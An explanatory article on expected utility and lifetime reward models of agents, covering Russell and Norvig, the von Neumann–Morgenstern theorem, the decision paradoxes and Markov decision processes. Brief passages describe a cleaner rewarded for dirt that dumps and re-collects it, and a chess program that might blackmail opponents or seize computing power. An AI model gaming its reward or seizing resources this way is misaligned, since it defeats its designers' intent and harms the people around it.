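# Expected utility maximisation and lifetime reward maximisation as models of what an agent pursues

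## Rational agents, performance measures and the two models

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes an environment and acts on it, such as a thermostat, a chess program, a taxi driver or a corporation. Researchers have two standard formal models of what an agent pursues. Expected utility maximisation comes from decision theory and economics. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Lifetime reward maximisation is the model behind reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. The agent receives a number, called the reward, at every step and acts to maximise the expected total over its lifetime.

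Both models grew out of an older idea about rational action. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces it to Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means, not ends. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld proposed weighting the value of each outcome by its probability. Daniel Bernoulli later replaced external values such as money with an internal quantity, utility, and in the twentieth century John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the utility function from axioms about consistent preferences. AI researchers of the 1940s and 1950s needed a definition of intelligence, and the one that prevailed came from this tradition: a machine is intelligent to the extent that one can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

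### Agents, histories and policies

At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment changes. The agent's history is the sequence of observations and actions up to some time. A policy is a rule that gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions, for each history. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents* of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (2010) call an observation a "percept" and a policy an "agent function". Their agent function depends only on the observations. The two definitions are equivalent for an agent that does not randomise, because its policy and observations determine its actions.

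In principle, one could write any policy as a table with a row for each possible sequence of observations. For chess, the table would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A real agent therefore runs a compact program that produces the same actions as the table. The policy describes the agent's external behaviour, and quite different programs can implement the same policy.

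The definition of an agent is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, which displays "4" after certain keystrokes. Russell and Norvig accept this, but add that analysing a calculator this way would hardly help anyone to understand it. They use the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not to sort the world into agents and non-agents.

### What makes an agent rational

A designer needs a performance measure to say that one policy is better than another. This measure scores the sequence of states the environment passes through. Russell and Norvig define a rational agent as one that, for each possible sequence of observations, selects the action it can expect to maximise its performance measure, given the evidence in that sequence and its built-in knowledge. Which action is rational therefore depends on the measure, the agent's prior knowledge, the available actions and the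 observations so far. Under this definition, only consequences count. Russell and Norvig note in the fourth edition of *Intelligent Agents* (2020) that moral philosophy has several notions of the right thing to do, and that AI has generally stuck to consequentialism.

A rational agent in this sense maximises expected performance, since maximising actual performance would require omniscience. Russell and Norvig imagine a pedestrian who spots a friend across the Champs-Élysées, sees no traffic and starts to cross, but is killed by a cargo door that has fallen from an airliner at 33,000 feet. Crossing was still rational, because nothing the pedestrian had observed suggested that a door would fall.

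A rational agent can act on incomplete information, but the definition requires it to gather more whenever doing so raises its expected score. Suppose that crossing a road earns 10 points, a collision loses 10,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that a truck is coming. Crossing without looking has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10,000, or about −90. If looking first loses one point but lets the agent cross only when the road is clear, the expected value is 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.9.

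### A vacuum cleaner with two squares

The textbook's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The agent observes which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right or suck. Sucking cleans the current square, and clean squares stay clean. The agent knows all this, but not where it will start or where the dirt is. The designer awards one point for each clean square at each step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps. A simple policy is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

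Russell and Norvig assert that this policy is rational and leave the short proof to the reader. If the agent starts on A with both squares dirty, it cleans A in step 1, moves in step 2 and cleans B in step 3. Counting points after each action, it scores 1 + 1 + 998 × 2 = 1,998. No agent could do better, because cleaning both squares takes two sucks with a move between them. For every other initial arrangement of dirt, the policy also wastes no step while dirt remains, so it achieves the highest possible score. Its expected score is therefore the highest possible, whatever probabilities one assigns to the arrangements.

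Then the designer deducts one point for each movement. The policy keeps moving between two clean squares until its time runs out, and the deductions reduce its score by about half. A better agent visits the other square once, cleans it if necessary and then stays put, for instance by sucking at the clean floor, which loses no points.

| Floor at the start (agent on A) | Shuttling policy, no charge | Shuttling policy, one point per move | Agent that stops, one point per move |
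|---|---|---|---|
| Both dirty | 1,998 | 1,000 | 1,997 |
| Only B dirty | 1,999 | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Only A dirty | 2,000 | 1,001 | 1,999 |
| Both clean | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,999 |

If B is clean from the start, an omniscient agent would stay on A and score 2,000 points. The rational agent does not know this, so it gives up a point to check B. If A is clean, going to B raises the expected score whenever the chance that B is dirty exceeds 1 in 999.

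The better agent also needs a memory. A clean square B looks the same to an agent that began there as to one that has just come from A, but only the agent that began there should check the other square. The time can matter too, as students are asked to show in *Artificial Intelligence AIMA Exercises*, the textbook's exercise collection. Suppose dirt occasionally comes back, and the agent thinks the other square is equally likely to be dirty or clean. At step 500, a trip loses one point and gains roughly 250 on average. At step 999, it still loses one point but gains only half a point on average, so the agent should stay where it is.

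### The measure belongs to the designer

A less careful designer might reward the machine for collecting dirt instead of for clean floors. If the machine can also empty its bag, the best policy is then to suck up the dirt, dump it on the floor and suck it up again. In 1,000 steps it can collect the same patch 500 times, while an ordinary cleaner collects at most two patches and then gets no further reward. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), in the first edition of the textbook, describes a variant in which the agent brings in a load of dirt every morning. In both cases the agent is perfectly rational by the measure it was given. Russell and Norvig advise scoring the result the designer wants in the world, such as a clean floor, rather than the behaviour that seems likely to produce it.

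They also insist that the measure must score the environment rather than the agent's opinion of its own success, because otherwise an agent could become perfectly rational by deluding itself.

An agent need not contain a representation of its performance measure. Russell and Norvig said this in a 1995 footnote, where they described goals as the standard by which others will judge the design. Their example is a calculator's square-root function, a short loop that produces answers correct to 15 decimal places without containing any statement of what a good answer is. According to the study notes *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, the fourth edition of their textbook says that machines have no desires of their own, that the measure comes from the designer, and that a machine may or may not represent it explicitly.

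It is easy to confuse a designer's goal with the machine's. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a robot that fires at blue things, perhaps because the US Department of Homeland Security built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. The essay calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer" and attributes any goal of reducing the amount of blue in the world to the department, though an onlooker might attribute it to the robot.

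By 2020 Russell and Norvig no longer saw bad performance measures as only a matter of careless design. In the *Introduction* to the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, they call building machines that do the right thing by a given objective the "standard model" of AI, and elsewhere in the book they argue that it is probably not the right model in the long run. Driving, unlike chess, has no built-in objective. A car with the sole objective of safety would never leave the garage, and nobody can say in advance exactly how to trade risk, delay and discomfort against one another. The problem gets worse as machines become more capable: a chess program able to act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent or hijack extra computing power, since both would follow logically from making victory its only objective.

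The proposed replacement is a machine that pursues human objectives but is uncertain what they are. This uncertainty gives it a reason to ask permission and to let people switch it off. Suppose a planned action has a 0.6 probability of benefiting the machine's owner by 10 points and a 0.4 probability of harming the owner by 10 points. Acting has an expected value of 2 points, and doing nothing has a value of 0. Letting the owner decide has an expected value of 6, provided that the owner knows which case holds and vetoes the harmful one. A machine certain of the benefit would gain nothing by deferring. The machine in this example still maximises an expected value, so the criticism applies to the fixed objective rather than to maximisation. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that almost all the technical material in the book still belongs to the standard model.

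### From goals to utilities

A designer can build an agent in several ways without putting the performance measure itself inside it. The vacuum cleaner's policy needs only a simple reflex agent, which responds to the current observation alone. Russell and Norvig also describe a model-based reflex agent, which keeps track of the parts of the world it cannot currently see, and two designs that look ahead.

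A goal-based agent has a description of desirable situations, such as being at the passenger's destination, and searches for actions that lead to them. It is more flexible than a reflex agent because a new destination requires a new goal, not new rules. But a goal is either reached or not. Suppose a taxi can reach the station by motorway, which takes 20 minutes with probability 0.95 and 80 minutes otherwise, because of a jam, or by side streets, which always take 30 minutes. Both routes reach the station, so the goal alone gives no reason to prefer one.

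A utility-based agent can compare the two routes. If each minute subtracts one point, the motorway has an expected utility of −(0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 80) = −23, against −30 for the side streets, so the taxi takes the motorway. If a jam would also make the passenger miss a train, and that subtracts another 200 points, the motorway's expected utility falls to −33 and the taxi takes the side streets. When goals such as speed and safety conflict, the utility function also specifies how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Russell and Norvig describe a utility function as "essentially an internalization of the performance measure". An agent that maximises its utility is rational by the designer's standard as long as its utility function agrees with the performance measure.

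### The two models in symbols

Write π for a policy, o for an outcome, P(o | π) for the probability of that outcome under the policy, and U for the utility function. An expected utility maximiser follows the policy with the highest value of

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

For the other model, write rₜ for the reward at step t, T for the length of the agent's life and γ for the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A lifetime reward maximiser follows the policy with the highest value of

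V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · rₜ ], summed from t = 1 to t = T,

where E stands for the average over everything that might happen under the policy.

The vacuum cleaner fits both models. Its reward at each step is the number of clean squares, minus one if it has just moved, with T = 1,000 and γ = 1. If we treat its entire history as a single outcome whose utility is the total score, the two formulas rank all policies identically. A lifetime reward maximiser is in this sense an expected utility maximiser whose utility function is a sum over steps.

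Russell and Norvig describe two cleaners that achieve the same average cleanliness, one by doing mediocre work all day and the other by cleaning energetically but taking long breaks. Counting clean squares gives both the same score, but a utility function over whole histories can score them differently because it may reward steadiness itself.

The models also differ in that a utility function can score outcomes the agent will never observe, whereas a reward usually reaches the agent as feedback. In the textbook's example, a taxi program shakes up its passengers and loses its tips. A performance standard marks the loss as negative, and the learning part of the program then makes violent manoeuvres less likely. The standard is fixed outside the agent so that the agent cannot adjust it to suit its own behaviour.

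### A standard, a description or a mechanism

Anyone who says that an agent maximises expected utility, or lifetime reward, may be making one of three claims.

The claim that an agent maximises expected utility or lifetime reward may mean one of three things. It may set a standard for how the agent ought to choose, in which case an agent that chooses differently has made a mistake, and the mistake is not evidence against the model. It may be an as-if description, meaning that the agent's choices match those that would maximise some quantity, whether or not the agent computes that quantity. Or it may be a claim about what the agent computes, namely that its program represents outcomes or rewards, estimates how likely they are and compares the results.

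The shuttling vacuum cleaner shows how much these can differ. When there is no penalty for movement, it meets the standard and behaves as if it were maximising the score, but its program is three lines long and contains no points, probabilities or comparisons. If it loses a point for each movement, the same behaviour fails the standard, although the cleaner still behaves as if it were maximising the old score. Conversely, a program may multiply utilities by probabilities at every step, run out of time before it has compared all its options, and choose worse than a simple rule would have.

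In their textbook, Russell and Norvig make the general claim that any rational agent "must behave as if it possesses a utility function". Russell similarly writes that an agent with consistent preferences "can be viewed as" having one. Neither statement implies that the agent contains a utility function.

The three claims also need different evidence. One can defend the standard by argument, for example by showing that agents who violate it end up worse off by their own preferences. An as-if description has to fit the agent's choices, including those in unfamiliar situations. Testing a claim about computation requires inspecting the program, or running experiments that change what the agent believes and track what it then does. The dung beetle in Russell and Norvig's chapter shows why unfamiliar situations matter. After laying its eggs, it fetches a ball of dung to plug the nest, as an agent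 that wanted a sealed nest would. But if someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle carries on and makes the motions of plugging the entrance without it.

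## How consistent preferences yield a utility function

Russell and Norvig's claim that any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function rests on a theorem from economics. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern started with only an agent's preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the agent's preference relation specifies which of two lotteries it ranks at least as high as the other. If the preference relation satisfies four conditions, called axioms, one can derive a utility function from it, and the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

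### The four axioms

Write L ≽ M if the agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M, L ≻ M if it strictly prefers L, and L ∼ M if it is indifferent. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) has the axioms in this form, which differs slightly from the original:

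| Axiom | In symbols, for all lotteries L, M and N | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | L ≽ M or M ≽ L | The agent can rank any two lotteries, if only as equally good |
| Transitivity | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N | The ranking never runs in a circle |
| Independence | For 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged |
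| Continuity | If L ≽ M ≽ N, then M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N for some p from 0 to 1 | If one lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good |

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but not to be unable to compare them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) contrasts being equally satisfied with an apple and a banana, which is indifference, with being unable to compare justice and mercy. Transitivity rules out circular preferences, which would let a trader charge the agent for each of a series of swaps that ends with the option it started with.

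Bowling and colleagues explain independence with two coins of the same bias. The first gives an apple on heads and chocolate on tails, and the second gives a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. An agent that prefers apples to bananas must prefer to flip the first coin, whatever the bias, because both coins give chocolate on tails. Continuity requires that, for some bias, the agent would be just as happy with a banana as with flipping a coin that gives an apple or chocolate.

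### Building the utility function

The theorem is that a preference relation satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(o) · u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) · u(o),

where L(o) is the probability of outcome o under L. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, formalised the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, so a computer has checked the steps. When the number of outcomes is finite, the main idea is short.

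Let A be the best outcome and C the worst. If the agent is indifferent between them, it is indifferent between all lotteries and any constant u will do, so suppose that A ≻ C. In lotteries between A and C, the agent then always prefers a higher chance of A. For example, 0.8A + 0.2C and 0.7A + 0.3C can each be treated as a draw from ten equally likely tickets. Seven tickets give A in both lotteries, two give C in both, and the remaining ticket gives A in the first lottery and C in the second. By independence, the nine shared tickets don't affect the agent's preference, so it prefers the first lottery.

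For any other outcome B, continuity guarantees a probability p at which B ∼ pA + (1 − p)C. This p is unique, since any higher chance of A would be better than B and any lower chance worse. We define u(B) = p. The same rule gives u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0.

Finally, take any lottery and replace each outcome with the mixture of A and C that the agent considers equally good. By independence, no replacement changes the lottery's rank. Only A and C remain, and the probability of A is Σ L(o) · u(o), the expected utility. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of A, it ranks all lotteries by expected utility.

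Suppose an agent likes apples best, bananas second and chocolate least, and its break-even probability for a banana is p = 0.7. The utilities are then 1, 0.7 and 0. Now suppose a lottery gives a 0.5 chance of an apple, 0.3 of a banana and 0.2 of chocolate. The agent values a banana as much as a 0.7 chance of an apple with chocolate otherwise, so it values the whole lottery as much as a 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71 chance of an apple with chocolate otherwise. Since 0.71 is slightly more than 0.7, the agent prefers the lottery to a certain banana.

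Li gets the same three probabilities by mixing two lotteries, (0.7, 0.3, 0) with weight 0.6 and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weight 0.4. Their expected utilities are 0.91 and 0.41, and 0.6 × 0.91 + 0.4 × 0.41 is again 0.71. The calculation treats a two-stage lottery as the same as a one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities, so the agent must not care how those probabilities arise. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of a parent who is indifferent between giving a car to her son and giving it to her daughter, but would rather flip a coin because that is fair. Her preference violates independence, under which a mixture of two equally good outcomes is as good as either.

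### Utilities have no natural zero or unit

We can replace u with v = au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number, much as we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. Because probabilities sum to 1, the expected value of v is a times the expected value of u, plus b, so the lottery that ranked highest before still ranks highest. With a = 200 and b = −50, the apple, banana and chocolate have utilities of 150, 90 and −50, and the new lottery has an expected utility of 92, still just above the banana.

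Only changes of this kind preserve all the agent's preferences. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the three outcomes in order. But an agent with the squared utilities would exchange a banana for a 0.6 chance of an apple and a 0.4 chance of chocolate, which the original agent would refuse. The preferences determine the ratios between gaps in utility as well as the order. On either of the two equivalent scales, the step from banana to apple is three-sevenths of the step from chocolate to banana.

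The theorem therefore gives no way to compare utilities between agents. If a second agent's utility for a banana is 0.2, we can't infer that it enjoys bananas less than the first agent does. Multiplying all its utilities by 1,000 would make its gains look enormous beside the first agent's, but would change none of its choices. Adding up the utilities of several agents requires a further rule to fix the scales. *VNM expected utility theory* suggests giving every member's utilities the same mean and variance for group decisions, and describes this as a way to share power, not welfare.

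The numbers also reflect the agent's attitude to risk. Suppose someone with $100 refuses to exchange it for a 10 per cent chance of $1,000. The gamble's average payout is also $100, but the refusal means only that u($100) is greater than 0.1 × u($1,000) + 0.9 × u($0).

### Savage derives probabilities as well

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the probabilities in advance. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage dropped this assumption. His agent chooses between acts, and each act gives an outcome for every possible state of the world. For example, a cook making an omelette decides whether to add one more egg without knowing if it is rotten. If the cook adds it, the omelette is large if the egg is fresh and ruined if it is rotten. Leaving the egg out produces a small omelette in either case.

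Savage's axioms resemble the earlier four, but the sure-thing principle replaces independence. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome whenever an event does not occur, the agent's preference between them may depend only on their outcomes when it does. Savage showed that preferences satisfying the axioms determine a unique probability for every event and a utility function that is again fixed except for its zero and unit.

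Preferences between bets can reveal probabilities. Suppose the cook is about to draw one of 100 numbered balls and would be equally happy to bet on any of them, so each has a probability of 0.01. If the cook is indifferent between winning a prize if the egg is fresh and winning it if the ball is one of a chosen 90, the egg is fresh with probability 0.9. With utilities of 1 for a large omelette, 0.7 for a small one and 0 for a ruined one, adding the egg has an expected utility of 0.9, which is better than settling for a small omelette. Exact probabilities require ever finer comparisons, so Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states, although *Realism and representations in decision theory* notes that similar results exist for finite sets.

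### Dreier on what there is to maximise

Utilities are derived from the agent's preferences. The banana has a utility of 0.7 because the agent is indifferent between it and a 0.7 chance of an apple, so that utility cannot be used to explain the indifference.

The philosopher James Dreier pointed out that the theorem describes preferences that already obey the axioms and does not give the agent a separate quantity to maximise. An agent with circular preferences has no utility function, so it cannot be doing badly at maximising one. For an agent with consistent preferences, the advice "maximise your expected utility" means only that it should choose what it prefers. The view that preferences define utility is called constructivism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Dreier's 1996 discussion of it.

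Some realists about utility disagree. They hold that utility measures something real, such as the strength of a desire, and that choices are only one source of evidence about it. On their view the advice has content, but the theorem no longer justifies it, because one still has to argue that an agent should average the strengths of its desires. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran also starts from probability and utility and derives preferences from them, beginning with the principle that an act is better if it is better in every state.

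Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the conclusion of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem as a claim that the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Even this as-if claim yields testable predictions. With three ranked outcomes, the probability at which the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble on the best and worst determines its ranking of every lottery over them, so a few choices can refute the claim. Researchers have run such tests on people for decades, and more recently on language models.

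### The Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which most people violate independence. One can present them as a draw from 100 equally likely tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| L₂ | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| L₃ | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| L₄ | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

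Most people prefer L₁ to L₂, giving up one ticket in a hundred for a far larger prize. Most also prefer L₄ to L₃, because L₄ makes them millionaires for certain. Write u₁ for the utility of $1 million and u₅ for that of $5 million, and set u($0) = 0, as the choice of zero is free. Then:

L₁ ≻ L₂ means that 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

L₄ ≻ L₃ means that u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅, and so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅.

No utilities satisfy both. An expected utility maximiser may be cautious and choose L₂ and L₄, or bold and choose L₁ and L₃, but it cannot choose L₁ and L₄. The two pairs differ only in the last column, where the lotteries within each pair pay the same, so under independence that column should not affect the choice.

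In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a similar problem with Savage's probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, which implies that they consider red more probable than black. But most would also rather win on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies the reverse. People seem to prefer bets with known odds, and no single set of probabilities represents that preference.

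As a description of people, expected utility theory also has a problem with small gambles, because it makes mild caution about $100 imply absurd caution about large sums. In 2000 Matthew Rabin proved that an expected utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum. For someone who values each extra dollar less than the one before, refusing the small bet means that the utility of an extra dollar falls by at least an eleventh with every $210 of added wealth. These falls compound, so even an unlimited prize adds only a limited amount of utility.

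### What prospect theory changes

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose, not how they should. Its first change to expected utility theory is that people evaluate outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, instead of as final wealth. A loss also counts for more than a gain of the same size. If, for simplicity, a lost dollar counts twice as much as a gained one, Rabin's small bet is worth 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 200 = −45, so the person declines it. But the same person accepts a bet with even chances of losing $1,000 and winning more than $2,000.

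Prospect theory's second change is to replace probabilities with decision weights. These typically give too much weight to small probabilities and to the difference between near certainty and certainty. Choosing L₄ over L₃ raises the chance of winning at least $1 million from 99 to 100 per cent, while choosing L₂ over L₁ raises it from 10 to 11 per cent. If a person gives more weight to the increase from 99 to 100 per cent, they can make both common choices.

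### Two replies to the paradoxes

Many decision theorists accept such evidence about people but still treat expected utility as the standard of rational choice. They regard the Allais choices as errors, like mistakes in arithmetic. In their view, people are wrongly influenced by a column in the table of tickets that is the same for both options.

A more charitable version of this reply is that the table leaves out regret. Someone who draws ticket 1 under L₃ gets nothing and also regrets passing up a certain million. If "nothing, with regret" is a separate outcome with its own utility, the contradiction disappears. But the regret has to be severe. With u₁ = 1 and u₅ = 1.2, the common choices require "nothing, with regret" to have a utility below −1, which puts it further below plain nothing than $1 million is above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more generally that if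 theorists may split outcomes whenever choices look inconsistent, the axioms risk not ruling out any pattern of choices.

The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that rationality requires independence. Two people might both prefer one cup of coffee to an even chance of none or two, but for different reasons. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares more about being sure of some coffee than about the chance of extra. Expected utility theory has to give both people a utility function in which the second cup adds less than the first, which misdescribes the second person's tastes.

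Buchak's risk-weighted theory, published in 2013, separates the two attitudes. Put the outcomes in order from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ. The value of an option is

u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)], summed from i = 2 to n,

where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², unlikely improvements count for less. With this r, and with u₁ = 1 and u₅ = 2, the four Allais lotteries have values of 0.02, 0.0121, 0.9901 and 1, which matches the common choices. Buchak's theory generalises one that the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982. In *Expected utility* (2002), Quiggin treats the philosopher John Rawls's rule of looking only at the worst possible outcome as an extreme form of such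 weighting.

An agent that gives up independence can have reason to refuse free information. Suppose the agent with r(p) = p² must choose between L₃ and L₄, and we first offer to reveal whether its ticket is among the first eleven. If the ticket is among them, the agent chooses between $1 million for certain, worth 1, and a 10/11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so it gambles. Accepting the information therefore amounts to getting L₃, which the agent ranks below L₄ before it learns anything. It would rather refuse the information and commit itself to L₄. An expected utility maximiser never has a reason to refuse information that is free and changes nothing else.

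Some defenders of rival theories deny that their rules have such effects, and others accept them. They disagree over what an agent should evaluate. If it may judge each branch of a plan separately, independence is hard to reject. Buchak's agent judges the whole spread of possible results, so the value it places on a guaranteed million depends on the other branches it might have ended up in.

### Utilities without continuity

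Continuity can also look too strong. *VNM expected utility theory* points out that, under this axiom, an agent that prefers green socks to red ones must be willing to give up some small chance of immortality to get them. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome that is infinitely bad, such as a critical safety failure. Let P and Q be safe lotteries with P ≻ Q. Adding any chance of the failure to P, however small, makes it worse than Q. No probability of failure leaves the agent indifferent between the two, so continuity fails.

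In 1954 Melvin Hausner worked out what follows from the other three axioms alone. Each outcome's utility is then a list of numbers, or vector. The agent averages each entry by probability, as before, and prefers the option with the larger number at the first entry where the lists differ. A finite list is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but in general the list may have to be infinite. According to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025), von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered utilities of this kind.

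Suppose the first entry is minus the probability of a safety failure and the second is the expected number of points. A plan with a 0.001 chance of failure and 100 points has the value (−0.001, 100). A safe plan with one point has the value (0, 1), and the agent chooses it. No fixed penalty for failure could reproduce this rule. With a penalty of a million points, a 0.00001 chance of failure lowers the expected total by only 10 points, so an agent that maximises that total would accept the risk to gain 99 more points. With a larger penalty, it would still accept a small enough chance of failure.

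The second entry matters only when two options tie exactly on the first. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with a four-step planning problem, in which the best plan gives up a high reward when the other direction is safer and goes for the reward when the starting state makes both directions equally safe. *VNM expected utility theory* argues that exact ties would be rare in practice, and that an agent unable to separate two options by their first entry should usually keep thinking. An agent that ranks options this way would therefore behave almost exactly like an ordinary expected utility maximiser whose utility function is the first entry. It would also give up any amount of reward for the slightest improvement in safety. People accept a tiny risk of death for a small gain when they cross a road to buy a newspaper, so even their preferences about death seem to fit continuity better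 than Hausner's lists.

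## Adding up reward over a lifetime

In Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, each outcome has a single number, even when the outcome is an entire life. In reinforcement learning, that number is the sum of the rewards from each step. The designer has to decide how many steps to count and whether later rewards count for less, and these decisions can change which policy is best.

### Reward now and reward later

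Singh, Norvig and Cohn (1997), in *Agents and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced programmers to the model using the example of a building with ten floors and three lifts. Every half second or so, a program reads the buttons and decides whether each lift should go up, go down or stop. At each step, the designer deducts 50 points for every floor with people waiting and 1 point for every moving lift, to keep waits short and save energy. The optimal policy is the one that "maximizes the expected sum of the rewards it receives over its lifetime".

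Suppose an empty lift is passing the seventh floor on its way up, and people on floors 7, 8 and 9 want to go down. Stopping at 7 gives the best immediate reward, because it leaves people waiting on only two floors. But the lift would have to take those passengers down before it could return for the others. Say that everyone is going to floor 1, the other lifts are idle, travelling one floor takes one step and stops take no time. By the time everyone has arrived, a lift that stops at 7 first has lost 1,472 points, compared with only 460 for one that goes up to 9 and collects people on the way down.

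A good program therefore needs to estimate the long-term consequences of each action. Singh and colleagues call this quantity "utility" and define it as the expected immediate reward plus the rewards over the rest of the agent's life, assuming the best policy from then on. It is more commonly called value, which avoids confusion with the utility that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from preferences. Here the designer chooses the rewards, and the values follow from them.

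### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The standard setting for calculating values is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and the expected reward R(s, a) for that action. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. If either depends on how long people have been waiting for a lift, the state has to include their waiting times.

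The textbook section *Decision Processes* has an example small enough to solve by hand. Each weekend Sam is healthy or sick, and chooses whether to party or relax.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance of being healthy next weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Relax | 7 | 0.95 |
| Healthy | Party | 10 | 0.7 |
| Sick | Relax | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sick | Party | 2 | 0.1 |

A policy's value function gives the expected discounted total from each state onwards. For the best policy, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

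V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ].

The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus γ times the average value of the state that follows. This is true because the discounted sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … equals r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + …), and the part in parentheses is also a discounted sum, starting one step later.

Take γ = 0.8 and guess that Sam should party when healthy and relax when sick. Writing H and S for the values of the two states, we get

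H = 10 + 0.8 × (0.7H + 0.3S)

S = 0 + 0.8 × (0.5H + 0.5S).

The equation for S gives S = ⅔H, and substituting this into the equation for H gives H ≈ 35.71 and S ≈ 23.81. To check the guess, we let Sam deviate from it once. Relaxing while healthy is worth 7 + 0.8 × (0.95 × 35.71 + 0.05 × 23.81) ≈ 35.10, which is less than 35.71. Partying while sick is worth 22.0, which is less than 23.81. These values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so the guess was right.

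A computer can find the policy without guessing by working backwards from the end of Sam's life. On the last weekend, Sam should party even when sick, because 2 points are better than none. With two weekends left, a sick Sam should relax, which is worth 4.8 points, compared with 4.24 for partying. As the number of remaining weekends grows, the values approach 35.71 when Sam is healthy and 23.81 when Sam is sick. This method, called value iteration, has to visit every state, and the lift problem has more than 10²² of them. Reinforcement learning programs instead estimate values from experience, so they concentrate on the states that occur.

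### Fixed, discounted and average totals

The best action can depend on how much time is left, as it did on Sam's last weekend. A clearer example is a choice between two options. Option A gives a reward of 1 at every step. Option B gives a reward of 20 at step 10 and nothing at any other step.

| How the agent adds up reward | A | B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total over 5 steps | 5 | 0 | A |
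| Total over 10 steps | 10 | 20 | B |
| Total over 30 steps | 30 | 20 | A |
| Endless life, discount factor 0.9 | 10 | 7.75 | A |
| Long-run average per step | 1 | 0 | A |

With the discount factor, A is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. B is worth 20 × 0.9⁹, or about 7.75.

B is better for any life of 10 to 19 steps, and the options tie at 20. No discount factor can reproduce that preference over an endless life, because the value of B divided by that of A is 20γ⁹(1 − γ), which is at most 0.77, at γ = 0.9. If γ is higher, A's payments after step 10 count for too much, and if it is lower, B's payment at step 10 counts for too little.

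These agents receive the same rewards and have the same beliefs, yet they choose differently, so the horizon is part of the goal. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore make the same point in *Reinforcement Learning* with an environment where the agent chooses once, at the start, among three actions. The first action is best over a short fixed horizon, where the three earn 6, 0 and 0. The second is best over an endless life with a discount factor of 0.9, where they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5. The third has the best long-run average, 11 per step.

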